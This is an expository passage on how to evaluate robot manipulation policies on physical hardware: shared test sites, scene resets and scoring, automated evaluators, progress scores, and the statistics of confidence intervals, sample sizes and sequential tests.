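The Real Robot Challenge instead kept eight three-fingered robots at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and let teams anywhere submit code. Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues (2021) argued in *Real Robot Challenge* that robots built by different laboratories inevitably vary a little, and that maintaining them takes time and often requires hardware experts. In the 2020 competition, seven teams used about 250 hours of robot time.

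Even robots in one building differ, so the system sent each submission to a robot chosen at random. For the final ranking, the organisers ran every team's code on several robots with the same set of goals, so a slightly faulty robot was less likely to determine the winner. By 2022, the organisers also ran the software that sends commands to the motors, and teams could not change it. The robots tested themselves after every run, which let them operate day and night without supervision.

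*Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) offered a similar service, TOTO, with a shared training dataset. Five institutions contributed methods to the first comparison without needing robots of their own. The tasks included unfamiliar objects, positions and lighting so that a policy could not do well just by memorising one scene.

#### RoboDojo's repeatability test

RoboDojo-RealEval, the physical part of RoboDojo, controls the surroundings more strictly than the earlier services. Two robot arms stand at a white table inside a frame with black curtains and three fixed lamps. Metal and 3D-printed parts hold the arms and the overhead camera in set positions. The frame fits three models of two-armed robot, each with six tasks. Running ten trials of each of the 18 tasks with π0.5 took 202 minutes, including time to reset the objects.

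Chen and colleagues tested whether this setup gives stable results by running three policies through all 18 tasks three times, for a total of 540 trials per policy. The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate across the three rounds.

| Policy | Overall standard deviation | Worst standard deviation on one task | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1.0 percentage points | 23.1 points | Storing objects in a safe |
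| GalaxeaVLA | 1.2 points | 15.3 points | Stacking bowls |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.3 points | 17.3 points | Storing objects in a safe |

The overall rates are steady enough to separate π0.5, which succeeded in 12.8% of trials on the leaderboard, from InternVLA-A1, which succeeded in 7.2%, but not to rank every policy. GalaxeaVLA leads the next policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, by half a percentage point, or one success in 180 trials.

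Results on a single task are much less reliable. On one task, π0.5's success rate had a standard deviation of 23.1 points across three rounds of ten trials, which means it had the same number of successes in two rounds and four more or four fewer in the third. Someone who saw only one round could have badly misjudged its ability to do that task.

The overall variation is also low partly because the tasks are hard, and a policy that always fails gives the same result every time. InternVLA-A1 failed every leaderboard trial on 15 of the 18 tasks, and in the repeatability test its success rate did not change on 14 of them. A policy that succeeded about half the time would probably vary more from round to round.

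Chen and colleagues introduce the test as a check of consistency across RoboDojo-RealEval platforms, but they report repeated rounds under one protocol and do not compare separate sites. The test is therefore evidence of repeatability, and it remains unknown whether a copy of the setup in another city would give the same results.

#### What ArmnetBench leaves unanswered

ArmnetBench uses much cheaper equipment. A station costs about $359 with one arm and $477 with two, and one operator can supervise three stations at once. Developers submit a policy as a software package that runs on a computer in the same room, so a slow internet connection does not delay the robot's movements.

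The first version had two single-arm stations and one two-armed station. For each task, all seven policies used the same station, which makes the comparison between policies fairer but mixes the effect of the task with that of the station. On the two-armed tasks, ACT succeeded in only 2.5% of trials, while Diffusion Policy came second with 35.8%. *ArmnetBench v0.1* concludes that the ranking depends on the type of robot. That may be true, but every two-armed trial took place at one station, where both policies used the blurry wrist camera.

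The single-arm results have a similar problem. If a policy does well at stacking blocks at one station and badly at inserting a tool at another, the cause could be the task, the camera or the arm. The researchers plan to run some of the same tasks and policies at several stations to measure how much results differ between stations. They also plan to add light boxes and checks on camera position.

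#### Costs and blind spots of central sites

A central site spares developers from buying robots, but the host has to pay for equipment and staff. Developers may also have to wait for a turn. Huang and colleagues object that this slows research and makes testing less transparent. RoboDojo addresses part of the objection by publishing its hardware design and videos of the trials. It also lets developers run a policy on their own server during private testing, so they can keep the model to themselves. Using a remote server can bring back network delay, because pictures and commands travel between the server and the robot.

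All policies at a central site face the same cameras, lamps and staff, which removes much of the variation between laboratories. However, developers can tune a policy to that one room without anyone noticing. RoboDojo guards against one form of this by also testing policies on secret object layouts and rejecting submissions whose results differ significantly from those on the public layouts. But the secret layouts keep the same table, curtains and camera positions, and developers train their policies on 100 demonstrations per task recorded in that setup. A policy could therefore pass the secret test and still fail against a different background. FurnitureBench gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be, since its policy lost between 7% and 25% of its performance on careful copies of the original setup.

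### Checking for drift with a reference policy

A kit or central site can also change after setup. Such a change may be why Kress-Gazit and colleagues' T-shirt-folding policy stopped working after their laboratory reorganised its space. A laboratory can check for these changes, known as drift, by running the same reference policy at the start and end of every day. Because the policy stays the same, a clear change in its results suggests that the robot or its surroundings have changed.

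A practical version of the check has five steps:

1. Choose a policy that uses all the cameras and a task on which it succeeds about 80% of the time. A policy that always fails cannot get worse, and one that never fails may not react to small changes. It should run from a saved copy on a local computer, because a company can update a language model that it hosts online.
2. Run it about 100 times over several days to establish its normal success rate. Use fixed starting layouts and a set of objects reserved for this check, so that they wear slowly.
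3. Before each daily check, clear the table and replay a recorded series of motor commands. Compare the arm's positions and the camera pictures with the original recording. If the arm ends up in the wrong place, the fault is probably mechanical. If only the pictures differ, the cause is probably a camera or the lighting.
4. Run the reference policy ten times in the morning and ten times in the evening. At RoboDojo's average speed, this would take about 22 minutes a day.
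5. Stop testing if the policy succeeds four times or fewer in either set of ten. Find the cause, and repeat any trials that took place since the last normal check.

With a normal success rate of 80%, chance alone would trigger the alarm about once in 160 checks. Each check would have a 63% chance of detecting a fall in the true rate to 40%, but only a 17% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. The laboratory should therefore also add up the results each week. Five days would give it 100 trials, enough to make a fall from 80% to 60% obvious.

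The check detects only changes that affect the reference policy. If that policy relies mostly on the wrist camera, it may keep succeeding after the front camera slips, while another policy starts to fail. The camera comparison in the third step and a second reference policy of a different kind both help catch such changes. Neither will reveal a fault that was already there when the laboratory measured the normal success rate. To find one, the laboratory would have to run the same reference policy at another site.

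## Resetting the scene and scoring the trial

Two laboratories with identical robots can still report different success rates if their operators put the objects in different places or disagree about what counts as success. The same operator usually resets the scene and scores the trial, repeats both tasks hundreds of times, and often knows which policy is running.

### Choosing where the objects start

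A success rate is an average over starting positions. To interpret it, a reader has to know the distribution of those positions, meaning which ones could occur and how often each one did. For ArmnetBench's eye-drops task, an evaluator might specify that the carton can stand anywhere in a marked square with equal probability, facing any direction, with the room lights on.

Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time when the carton starts near the middle of the table and 40% of the time when it starts near the edge. If 20 of 30 trials start near the middle and the rest near the edge, the expected result is 20 successes, or 67%. If only ten start near the middle, the expected result for the same policy is 16 successes, or 53%.

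*SCENEREPLICA* (Khargonkar, Allu and colleagues, 2023) provides 20 tabletop scenes that other laboratories can recreate. The team generated the scenes in simulation from 16 household objects in the YCB set. For each scene, a program divided the table into a 16-by-16 grid and kept only the squares that the robot's arm could reach. It then added five objects one at a time, each in a stable position and close to an earlier one, so that some objects partly hid others. From many candidate sets of 20 scenes, the team picked the one that covered the most resting positions while using each object about equally often. The robot has to pick up and move all five objects in each scene, for a total of 100 trials.

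The team left out piles of objects because they are hard to rebuild. The 100 trials therefore use a crowded but orderly table, and a robot that does well on them may still struggle with a bin of jumbled items.

### Restoring a scene from a picture

To rebuild a SceneReplica scene, the user sets the table height to 74.5 centimetres and points the robot's camera exactly as in the simulation. Software then lays a half-transparent image of the reference scene over the live camera feed, and the user moves each object until it lines up with its counterpart in the reference.

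One picture is enough because the camera and table heights are fixed, so each point on the tabletop appears at only one point in the picture. If the table were two centimetres too low, an object could line up on the screen and still stand in the wrong place. A laboratory with a different robot has to produce new reference pictures for that robot's camera but can keep the same scenes.

The order of the attempts also matters. The robot works through the five objects in sequence, so only the first attempt in a scene starts from the full arrangement shown in the reference picture. Removing a near object can uncover one behind it. Khargonkar and colleagues therefore test two orders, one that starts with the nearest object and one fixed in advance for each scene.

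### How an operator can favour a policy without noticing

An operator who has watched a policy fail when the carton was near the edge may start placing it nearer the middle without meaning to. ArmnetBench was open to this bias because its operators chose positions by hand, separately for each policy.

Discarding trials can also introduce bias. If operators look for a bad reset only after a failure, they will discard failures but keep successes that began from equally bad resets. They should check the scene before the policy starts, or review the starting images of all trials in the same way. *ArmnetBench v0.1* excludes two of 2,520 trials because of wrong resets, which is too few to have much effect.

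Blinding, which means keeping the operator or scorer from knowing which policy is running, is a good defence against bias. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in one part of its benchmark, where an operator runs two unnamed models one after the other with the same objects in the same arrangement. Blinding works less well when policies are easy to recognise. For example, an operator can probably tell a language model from a VLA if the language model pauses for a minute between movements.

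It is therefore safer if the operator does not choose the starting positions either. A program can draw them before testing begins, and every policy can then run from every position, in shuffled order. A photo taken just before each run lets others check the reset later.

### AutoEval: a robot that resets its own scene

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, handed both of the operator's jobs to software. Their system repeats the following loop:

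1. The policy under test runs for a fixed number of steps.
2. A success classifier looks at the final camera picture and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the drawer is open.
3. A second policy, trained only for resetting, puts the objects back into an acceptable starting state.
4. Another classifier checks the reset and repeats it if necessary. If the scene or the robot still needs attention after several attempts, the system sends a message to a person on call.

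At the end, the user receives a report with the success rate, videos of the trials, and the number of motor restarts and human interventions.

Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work. The success classifier needs about 1,000 pictures, which a person can collect in under ten minutes by steering the robot. The reset policy needs about 100 demonstrations, which take less than two hours. The demonstrations should cover resets after both successful and failed attempts, because a failed attempt can leave the objects almost anywhere.

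#### Agreement with human evaluators

Zhou and colleagues tested six policies on five tasks: opening and closing a drawer, putting a toy eggplant into a sink or a basket, and folding a cloth. They ran each policy on each task 50 times with AutoEval and 50 times with a human evaluator. The average correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.942, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

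The AutoEval paper also checks whether the system ranks policies in the same order as human evaluation. For each policy, the paper takes the pairs that AutoEval ordered wrongly and finds the largest difference in human-measured success rate among them. These differences averaged 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, so AutoEval rarely confused policies that were clearly different.

Neither measure shows that AutoEval's success rates are accurate, because a system that added ten percentage points to every policy's true rate would still get a perfect result on both.

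#### Speed and failures

In a 24-hour run on the drawer tasks, one AutoEval station completed about 850 trials with three human interventions. It was slightly slower per hour than a person, but it kept going overnight. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a day of testing takes about three minutes of human work, versus about 16 hours to run the same trials by hand. They expect the robot to stand idle for about five hours of that day, waiting for someone to respond.

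When the team tested one policy nine times in a row, with 50 trials each time, the first seven success rates stayed within about ten percentage points of one another. After about eight hours, the success rate fell because the inexpensive arm's motors had overheated. A policy tested at the end of the queue would therefore have looked worse than it was. The team now stops the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

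In AutoEval, a failed reset can also cause a scoring error. In a close check of 50 eggplant trials, Zhou and colleagues found three false successes, which they attribute mainly to failed resets. If the eggplant is still in the sink when a trial begins, the final image will show it there even if the policy has done nothing. Three false successes in 50 trials would raise the measured success rate by six percentage points.

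### ScaleEvals: testing without resets

*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) eliminates the reset. A vision-language model writes a task based on the objects on the table, along with a scoring checklist. The policy attempts the task, another model scores the video, and the next task starts from wherever the objects ended up. For instance, if the robot dropped a marker beside a cup, the next instruction might be to push the cup to the left. Acrylic barriers keep the objects within reach.

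This cut active human work per 100 trials from four hours to five minutes, and each station completed 23.0 trials an hour, compared with 14.8 under manual testing.

The disadvantage is that each policy's actions partly determine the starting conditions of its later trials. A policy that leaves objects in the open will tend to get easier starting positions than one that pushes them into a corner. Successive trials also depend on one another, which affects how much evidence each one adds. Since two policies rarely receive exactly the same task, Sandhu and colleagues have to compare them on tasks that software classifies as similar.

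They ran 350 reset-free trials for each of five policies and compared the results with a conventional test of up to 40 trials per policy. Both methods produced the same top three policies but ordered the bottom two differently. The success rates differed more than the rankings did. DreamZero, the best policy, succeeded in 13.1% of the reset-free trials and 31.6% of the conventional ones. For GR00T N1.6, the figures were 0.6% and 12.5%.

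Reset-free testing is therefore a low-effort way to find out which policies deserve a closer look, and Sandhu and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. It is poorly suited to testing claims about a specific starting state, such as whether a robot can open a fully shut drawer. Their task writer also avoids some kinds of task entirely, including pouring liquids, folding cloth and pressing buttons.

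### Success rate and progress score

Most studies report a success rate, and a growing number add a progress score, which gives credit for unfinished trials. Suppose an evaluator runs N trials of a task with K criteria, and the policy meets s of the criteria in a given trial. The two measures are then:

success rate = number of trials that meet the full success criterion ÷ N

progress score = sum of s over all trials ÷ (N × K)

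Nguyen and colleagues use both measures in RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track. They trained five VLAs on the same 100 demonstrations of each task and gave each policy 25 trials per task. There were 20 tasks, five for each of four robots.

One task was to close a laptop. Its four criteria were touching and lowering the lid, getting it halfway down, nearly closing it, and closing it fully. A policy called MolmoAct2 nearly closed the lid in 24 of 25 trials but finished the job in only seven. Seven trials therefore met all four criteria, 17 met three, and the remaining one met only the first:

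progress score = (7 × 4 + 17 × 3 + 1 × 1) ÷ (25 × 4) = 80%

success rate = 7 ÷ 25 = 28%

The gap reflects a specific weakness in MolmoAct2, which could do everything except the final push. Another policy, G0.5, touched and lowered the lid in every trial but got it halfway down only once, for a progress score of 26% and a success rate of zero. A developer would need to fix different problems in the two policies.

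A progress score is most useful when every policy fails, because success rates can't distinguish between policies that all score zero. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, none of the five policies completed any of the five tasks, which included carrying a box and folding a towel, but average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. The policies also had different strengths. π0.5, for example, reached 44% on loading clothes into a washing machine but less than 3% on hanging up keys.

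#### What a progress score can hide

A progress score depends on how the evaluator divides up the task. If Nguyen and colleagues had counted touching the lid and lowering it as separate criteria, the laptop task would have had five criteria, and G0.5's score would have risen from 26% to 41% without any change in what the robot did.

A progress score also doesn't determine the success rate. GR00T N1.7 had a progress score of 71% on a one-arm drawer task and 68% on a two-arm drawer task, but it succeeded in 64% of trials on the first and 4% on the second.

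Publishing the number of trials that reached each stage, as Nguyen and colleagues do for the laptop task, avoids much of this confusion. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robot trials, reports the share of trials that reach 25%, 50% and 75% progress. It also measures how well a policy recovers after losing progress, for example by dropping something it had picked up. Evaluators also need a rule for whether to score such a trial by its best moment or its end, because the results can be quite different.

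### Stopped trials, reruns and human help

In the Fine-tune Track, if an evaluator stops a trial because the robot is moving in a way that could break something, the trial counts as a failure and gets a progress score of zero, whatever the robot had achieved by then.

Nguyen and colleagues also ended two whole sets of trials early and scored the trials they didn't run as zeros. They stopped testing a policy called LingBot-VLA v2 on the two-armed drawer task after one trial, leaving 24 unrun, and GR00T N1.7 on a microwave task after nine, leaving 16. This noticeably affected the averages. LingBot's success rate over the five two-armed tasks was 30.4%, but it would have been 38% without the drawer task.

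Counting the missing trials as failures makes sense when the aim is to find a policy that people can use, since nobody can use one that is too risky to run. But only one of LingBot's 25 zeros was observed, and the scoring rule assigned the other 24. The published table gives its drawer result as zero with a standard error of zero, which makes it look far more certain than a single trial allows. The rule would also be misleading in a test of dangerous capability, because a policy that almost completed a harmful task before the operator intervened would get the same score as one that never moved.

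AutoEval does the opposite with some robot faults. When a motor fails during a trial, it reruns the trial and leaves the interrupted attempt out of the success rate. That would be fair if motor failures were random, but Zhou and colleagues attribute many of them to the robot hitting the scene too hard, which the policy may have caused. Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed, 20 fail and 30 disable a motor. Its success rate is 71% if the evaluator excludes the motor failures and 50% if the evaluator counts them as failed attempts.

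A better rule is to rerun a trial only when the policy could not have caused the fault, as with a power cut. The evaluator should write the rule down before testing and publish the number of reruns for each policy.

If a robot drops a carton and picks it up again before time runs out, the success should count because recovering is part of the robot's ability. Resetting the scene for a second trial, however, gives the robot extra help. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time will succeed at least once in two independent trials 84% of the time, so an evaluator who keeps the better of two trials overstates the policy's single-trial success rate.

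Scoring should also distinguish between human help that restores the test setup and help that makes the task easier for the policy. The three interventions in AutoEval's 24-hour run restored the scene or the robot so that testing could continue. But if a person nudges an object back within reach during a trial, the policy no longer has to solve the problem it created. The simplest approach is to count that trial as a failure and give credit only for the progress made before the person stepped in.

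### Time limits

An evaluator also has to decide when a robot has run out of time. ArmnetBench left this decision to its operators, so a patient operator could have recorded more successes than an impatient one. ScaleEvals sets the limit by the task's estimated difficulty, from 30 seconds for the easiest tasks to two minutes for the hardest.

The time limit matters most for a policy that keeps correcting itself, as GPT-6 Astra did under Cai and colleagues' extended limit. Recording when each success occurred lets readers work out how many trials would have succeeded under any shorter limit, though not under a longer one. This calculation is less reliable for a policy that has information about how much time is left, as Astra did in Zhang and colleagues' trials, because it might have acted faster under a shorter limit.

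### Who decides whether a trial succeeded

Human scorers can disagree even when they see the same events, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues found when a robot poured out the ice correctly and then tipped the cup over. Evaluators should settle such cases in advance with a written criterion, which for the ice task would have to include whether the cup must still be upright at the end. Where a criterion still leaves room for judgement, averaging several scorers' marks reduces the influence of any one person.

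Adding a middle category does not always help. ArmnetBench's operators could mark a trial as suboptimal but did so in only 3.5% of cases. Even so, counting those trials as successes reverses the ranking of two policies with nearly equal scores. ACT leads MolmoAct 2 by 19.2% to 18.9% if only clean successes count, but MolmoAct 2 leads by 21.7% to 21.1% if suboptimal trials count as well.

Automatic scorers are consistent, but they can be too generous every time. ScaleEvals uses an off-the-shelf Gemini model to answer a yes-or-no question about each step of a task, such as whether the robot grasped the marker. Sandhu and colleagues compared 1,454 of the model's answers with human judgements, and 90.7% agreed.

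That figure overstates how well the model judges success, because the policies failed most of the steps and those failures were usually easy to identify. When the model marked a step as completed, people agreed only 66.7% of the time. It recognised 94.5% of the steps that the robot had completed. Together, these figures imply that people marked about 18% of the steps as completed, while the model marked about 25%. Most of the mistakes involved scenes where the camera could not clearly show depth or contact.

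The policies ranked in the same order after people corrected the scores. An automatic scorer like this one can therefore be good enough for comparing policies even though its percentages are too high. Anyone who wants to quote the percentages should have people check a random sample of trials, including some the model marked as successful.

### Checking a published score

Even a reported "success rate" may not be the share of trials that succeeded. RoboDojo sorts its simulated tasks into five groups, averages the results within each group, and then averages the five group scores. A task in a small group therefore counts for more than a task in a large one. In *HexaShell* (2026), which describes a system that lets coding agents control robots, the agent succeeded in 857 of 1,260 trials, or 68.0%, but its success rate by RoboDojo's method was 69.92%.

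RoboDojo publishes both a success rate and a score based on partial progress, which are easy to confuse. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard, where GPT-6 Astra has a success rate of 22.48% and a score of 28.97.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal which kind of figure a headline contains. Robocurve, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, tests AI models on real robots. It reported 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra on RoboDojo-RC Tier 1, a set of six tasks with 20 trials each. On one of the tasks, putting the cap on a pen, Astra's success rate was 60%, which means that eight of the 20 trials failed. Even if all 100 trials of the other tasks succeeded, the overall success rate would be:

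(100 + 12) ÷ 120 = 93.3%

So 97% cannot be a plain success rate. The most likely explanation is that the score includes partial credit, since the test's name suggests a link with RoboDojo, which awards partial credit. If the other five tasks had perfect scores, the eight failed pen trials would need to average about 55% progress to give 97%. That is plausible for a robot that picks up the pen and the cap but cannot fit them together.

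Unequal weights could also produce 97%, but only if pen capping counted for at most 7.5% of the total instead of one-sixth, as under equal weighting. Whatever the rule was, a reader who mistook 97% for a success rate would expect about four failures in 120 trials, but there were at least eight.

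## How many trials a claim needs

Even if operators reset and score every trial correctly, a few dozen trials give only a rough idea of how often a policy succeeds. A policy that scores 70% in one set of ten trials could easily score 50% or 90% in the next. The number of trials a team needs depends on whether it wants to estimate one policy's success rate, rule out a rare event, or show that one policy is better than another.

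### The uncertainty in a success rate

In the simplest model, each trial either succeeds or fails, with the same unknown probability of success every time. That probability is the policy's true success rate, the fraction of trials that would succeed if it were tested endlessly from the same distribution of starting positions. Trials are also independent, so the outcome of one does not change the probability of success in the next.

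A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates compatible with the observed trials. If many teams each ran an experiment and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval excludes only the success rates that would rarely produce the observed result. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the lower limit is 34.8%, because a policy with that true rate would succeed seven or more times in only 2.5% of experiments. The upper limit is 93.3%, because a policy with that rate would succeed seven or fewer times in only 2.5% of experiments.

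The Wilson interval is an approximation and is usually a little narrower. Jiang and colleagues use it in their audit of simulated benchmarks. For an observed success rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is centre ± half-width, where:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 7 successes in 10 trials, the interval's centre is 64.4% and its half-width is 24.8 percentage points. The table shows how the interval changes as the number of trials grows and the observed rate stays at 70%.

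| Result | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 34.8% to 93.3% | 39.7% to 89.2% |
| 14 of 20 | 45.7% to 88.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% |
| 35 of 50 | 55.4% to 82.1% | 56.2% to 80.9% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval averages close to 95% but can fall somewhat below it for particular rates, so the exact interval is the more cautious choice for a safety claim. Halving the width of either interval takes about four times as many trials, and even with 50 trials the range is still about 25 percentage points wide.

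### When an event never occurs

Suppose a robot carries a glass across a room 20 times and never drops it. If the true probability of a drop is r, the probability of 20 clean trials is (1 − r)²⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

The robot could therefore drop about one glass in seven and still have a reasonable chance of passing the test.

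The same equation gives the number of clean trials that a team needs to exclude a particular rate. To exclude a drop rate of 1%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, which rounds up to 299

Excluding a drop rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a drop. In general, n trials without a drop exclude rates above about 3 ÷ n. A team that decides in advance to tolerate one drop needs 473 trials instead of 299 to exclude a rate of 1%.

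The calculation also applies when every trial fails. GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 attempts to plug a connector into a socket with real robot arms, but its true success rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 23.8%. That would be a poor rate for a product, but an assessor who wants to show that a model cannot do something may need a much lower upper limit, depending on the harm involved.

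### Telling two policies apart

On ArmnetBench's eye-drops task, π0 succeeded in 21 of 30 trials and ACT in 19. Newcombe's method, which combines the two policies' Wilson intervals, gives a 95% interval for the difference in success rate from 17 percentage points in ACT's favour to 29 in π0's. The trials therefore do not show which policy is better at the task.

A direct test is a better way to compare two policies than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. If one policy succeeds in 50 of 100 trials and another in 65, their Wilson intervals are 40.4% to 59.6% and 55.3% to 73.6%. These overlap, but a direct test gives a p-value of about 3%, meaning that equally good policies would show a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%.

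A team can work out the necessary number of trials before it starts. Suppose the old policy's true rate is 60% and the new one's is 70%, and the team wants an 80% chance of a significant result. That chance is the test's power. With n trials per policy:

1. If both policies had a true rate of 65%, chance alone would make the observed difference vary with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ n). For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 times that amount.
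2. With true rates of 60% and 70%, the observed difference averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ n). It exceeds the threshold in 80% of experiments if the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations below 0.10.
3. The team therefore needs 0.10 = 1.96 × √(0.455 ÷ n) + 0.84 × √(0.45 ÷ n), which gives n = 356.

The comparison takes 712 trials in total, or about 13 hours of testing at RoboDojo's average speed. A language model that needs up to an hour per trial, as Astra did in some physical tests, could take 15 days of continuous running to finish its 356 trials.

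| True rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

With 50 trials per policy, a team would have about an 18% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. It could reliably detect a difference as large as 60% versus 85%. Small tests also exaggerate the improvements they find. When the true rates are 60% and 70%, the observed difference must be at least about 20 points to be significant, so a team that gets a significant improvement will report a gain about twice as large as the real one.

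#### Pairing the trials

A team can often use fewer trials by running both policies from the same initial conditions. The team learns which policy is better only from layouts where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the new policy alone succeeds on 15% of layouts and the old one alone on 5%. The difference is still ten points, but about 155 pairs of trials are now enough, because easy and hard layouts no longer add noise to the comparison.

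*Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a large comparison of this kind on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. In 10,030 pairs of simulated trials, the new policy and π0.5 both succeeded in 7,986 and both failed in 899. Only the new policy succeeded in 661 pairs, and only π0.5 in 484. The new policy's success rate was only 1.8 percentage points higher, but two equally good policies would produce a split as uneven as 661 to 484 less than once in a million experiments.

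Pairing works only if both policies start each paired trial under the same conditions. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which provides a program for checking this, cites a reported fault in LeRobot, a widely used robotics library. In LeRobot's LIBERO tests, the sequence of starting layouts depended on when the policy ended its trials. Two policies that worked at different speeds could therefore face different layouts even though the test appeared to be paired.

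### The Toyota study

In one of the most careful physical comparisons so far, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a policy learns a task better if it has first trained on many others (*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, 2025). They trained multitask policies, which they call large behavior models, on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, fine-tuned them on individual tasks, and compared them with policies trained on a single task.

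The team ran 50 real trials for each task, policy and condition, 1,800 in total. The conditions included familiar scenes, unfamiliar objects and robot stations that had supplied no training data for the task. The researchers grouped the trials into bundles. For each one, an operator used an image overlay to set up one initial condition, then ran every policy from it once, in random order, without knowing which policy was running. A slow change in the room's lighting would therefore affect all the policies about equally.

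Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds of the project, and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them. That error rate would matter little for a 20-point difference but could hide a difference of two or three points.

The fine-tuned models were significantly better across all tasks combined, but the results for individual tasks were less clear. Success rates differed significantly on only two of five long tasks, which included slicing an apple and fitting a bicycle brake rotor. The fine-tuned models had significantly better progress scores on four of the five.

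Barreiros and colleagues conclude that they could measure many of these effects only because they ran more trials than is usual in robotics. They warn of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". They did not review other papers to test this, but the arithmetic supports their concern. If 50 trials per policy are enough to detect only large differences, researchers who run 10 or 20 can easily miss a useful improvement or mistake luck for one.

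### Small gains on LIBERO

Jiang and colleagues looked for the same problem in published results from simulation, where trials are easy to run. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on the LIBERO simulation benchmark. Many of them claim to beat the previous best score, often by a small margin. The audit found that the published scores are enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of these claims.

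"Provably" matters here because most papers publish only an average. Suppose the previous best policy succeeded in 485 of 500 trials and a new one in 490 of the same 500. Those averages don't show whether the gain is significant, because that depends on which trials each policy failed. If the new policy succeeded wherever the old one did, their results differed in only five trials, all in the new policy's favour, and the gain is significant. If the two policies never failed in the same trial, the new one succeeded alone 15 times and the old one alone ten times, a difference that could easily be luck.

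The auditors therefore calculated the most and least favourable pattern of outcomes for each pair of published averages. They used a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an improvement. In this example, with ten tasks of 50 trials each, their formulas give three possible answers:

- One or two extra successes (0.2 to 0.4 points) cannot be significant under any pattern of outcomes.
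- Three to seven extra successes (0.6 to 1.4 points) may or may not be significant, depending on the pattern.
- Eight or more extra successes (at least 1.6 points) are significant under every pattern.

Readers cannot tell from the published averages which of the other 80% of claims are noise. Many are of the middle kind, so the audit does not show that all of them are. The share of provable claims was about the same on SimplerEnv (19.7%) but higher on RoboCasa (53.3%) and RoboTwin 2.0 (73.7%). Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher shares partly to those benchmarks having fewer published results, which leaves larger gaps between successive scores.

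Even a gain of several points can be inconclusive. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports average LIBERO scores of 87.9% for a standard policy and 91.5% for a modified one, with a p-value of 0.295. Two equally good policies would show a gap at least that large in about three out of ten experiments.

A simple remedy is to publish the starting state and outcome of every trial. Anyone could then run the paired test, which can detect much smaller gains than comparing averages.

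### Stopping early without fooling oneself

When trials are expensive, a team may want to check the results as they come in and stop once they are significant. Without a correction, this makes false positives more common because each check is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. If two policies are equally good, a team that tests once at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference in 5% of experiments. If it tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14%, and with ten points it is about 19%.

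The team can avoid this by planning its checks and applying a stricter standard at each one. With two checks, one halfway and one at the end, the p-value at either check has to be below 2.94% to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. To tell 60% from 70% with the same power as before, the team must be prepared to run 395 trials per policy instead of 356. But if the policies really differ by that much, the team can stop halfway in about 46% of experiments and will need about 304 trials per policy on average, 15% fewer than the original 356.

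Sequential tests go further and allow a check after every pair of trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues proposed a framework of this kind for robot policies in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better Than Mine?* (2025), and Barreiros and colleagues used it in the Toyota study. The test compares the paired outcomes in order until the evidence is strong enough or the planned trials run out. A simplified version shows how this can work:

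1. Start with a score of 1, and run the old and new policies from the same initial condition.
2. If only the new policy succeeds, multiply the score by 1.5. If only the old one succeeds, halve it. If both succeed or both fail, leave it unchanged.
3. Conclude that the new policy is better if the score reaches 20. Otherwise, continue with the next initial condition until the planned trials run out.

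If the policies are equally good, increases and decreases are equally likely, and their average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1. The score therefore does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the team checks it. The team can stop after eight disagreements in a row in favour of the new policy, or after ten in its favour and one against.

The Toyota team used a different test, which the statistician T. L. Lai published in 1988. It has the same 5% limit on false positives and reasonable power when trials are few. When any sequential test stops early, the observed difference tends to be too large, because a lucky streak makes stopping more likely. The team can conclude that the new policy is better, but it should not report that difference as the size of the improvement.

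### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume independent trials, but trials that share a day, an operator, an object or a starting layout tend to have similar outcomes. In the T-shirt experiment by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, for example, success depended heavily on the layout. Repeating a trial on a layout where the robot always succeeds adds little information about how it would do on a new layout.

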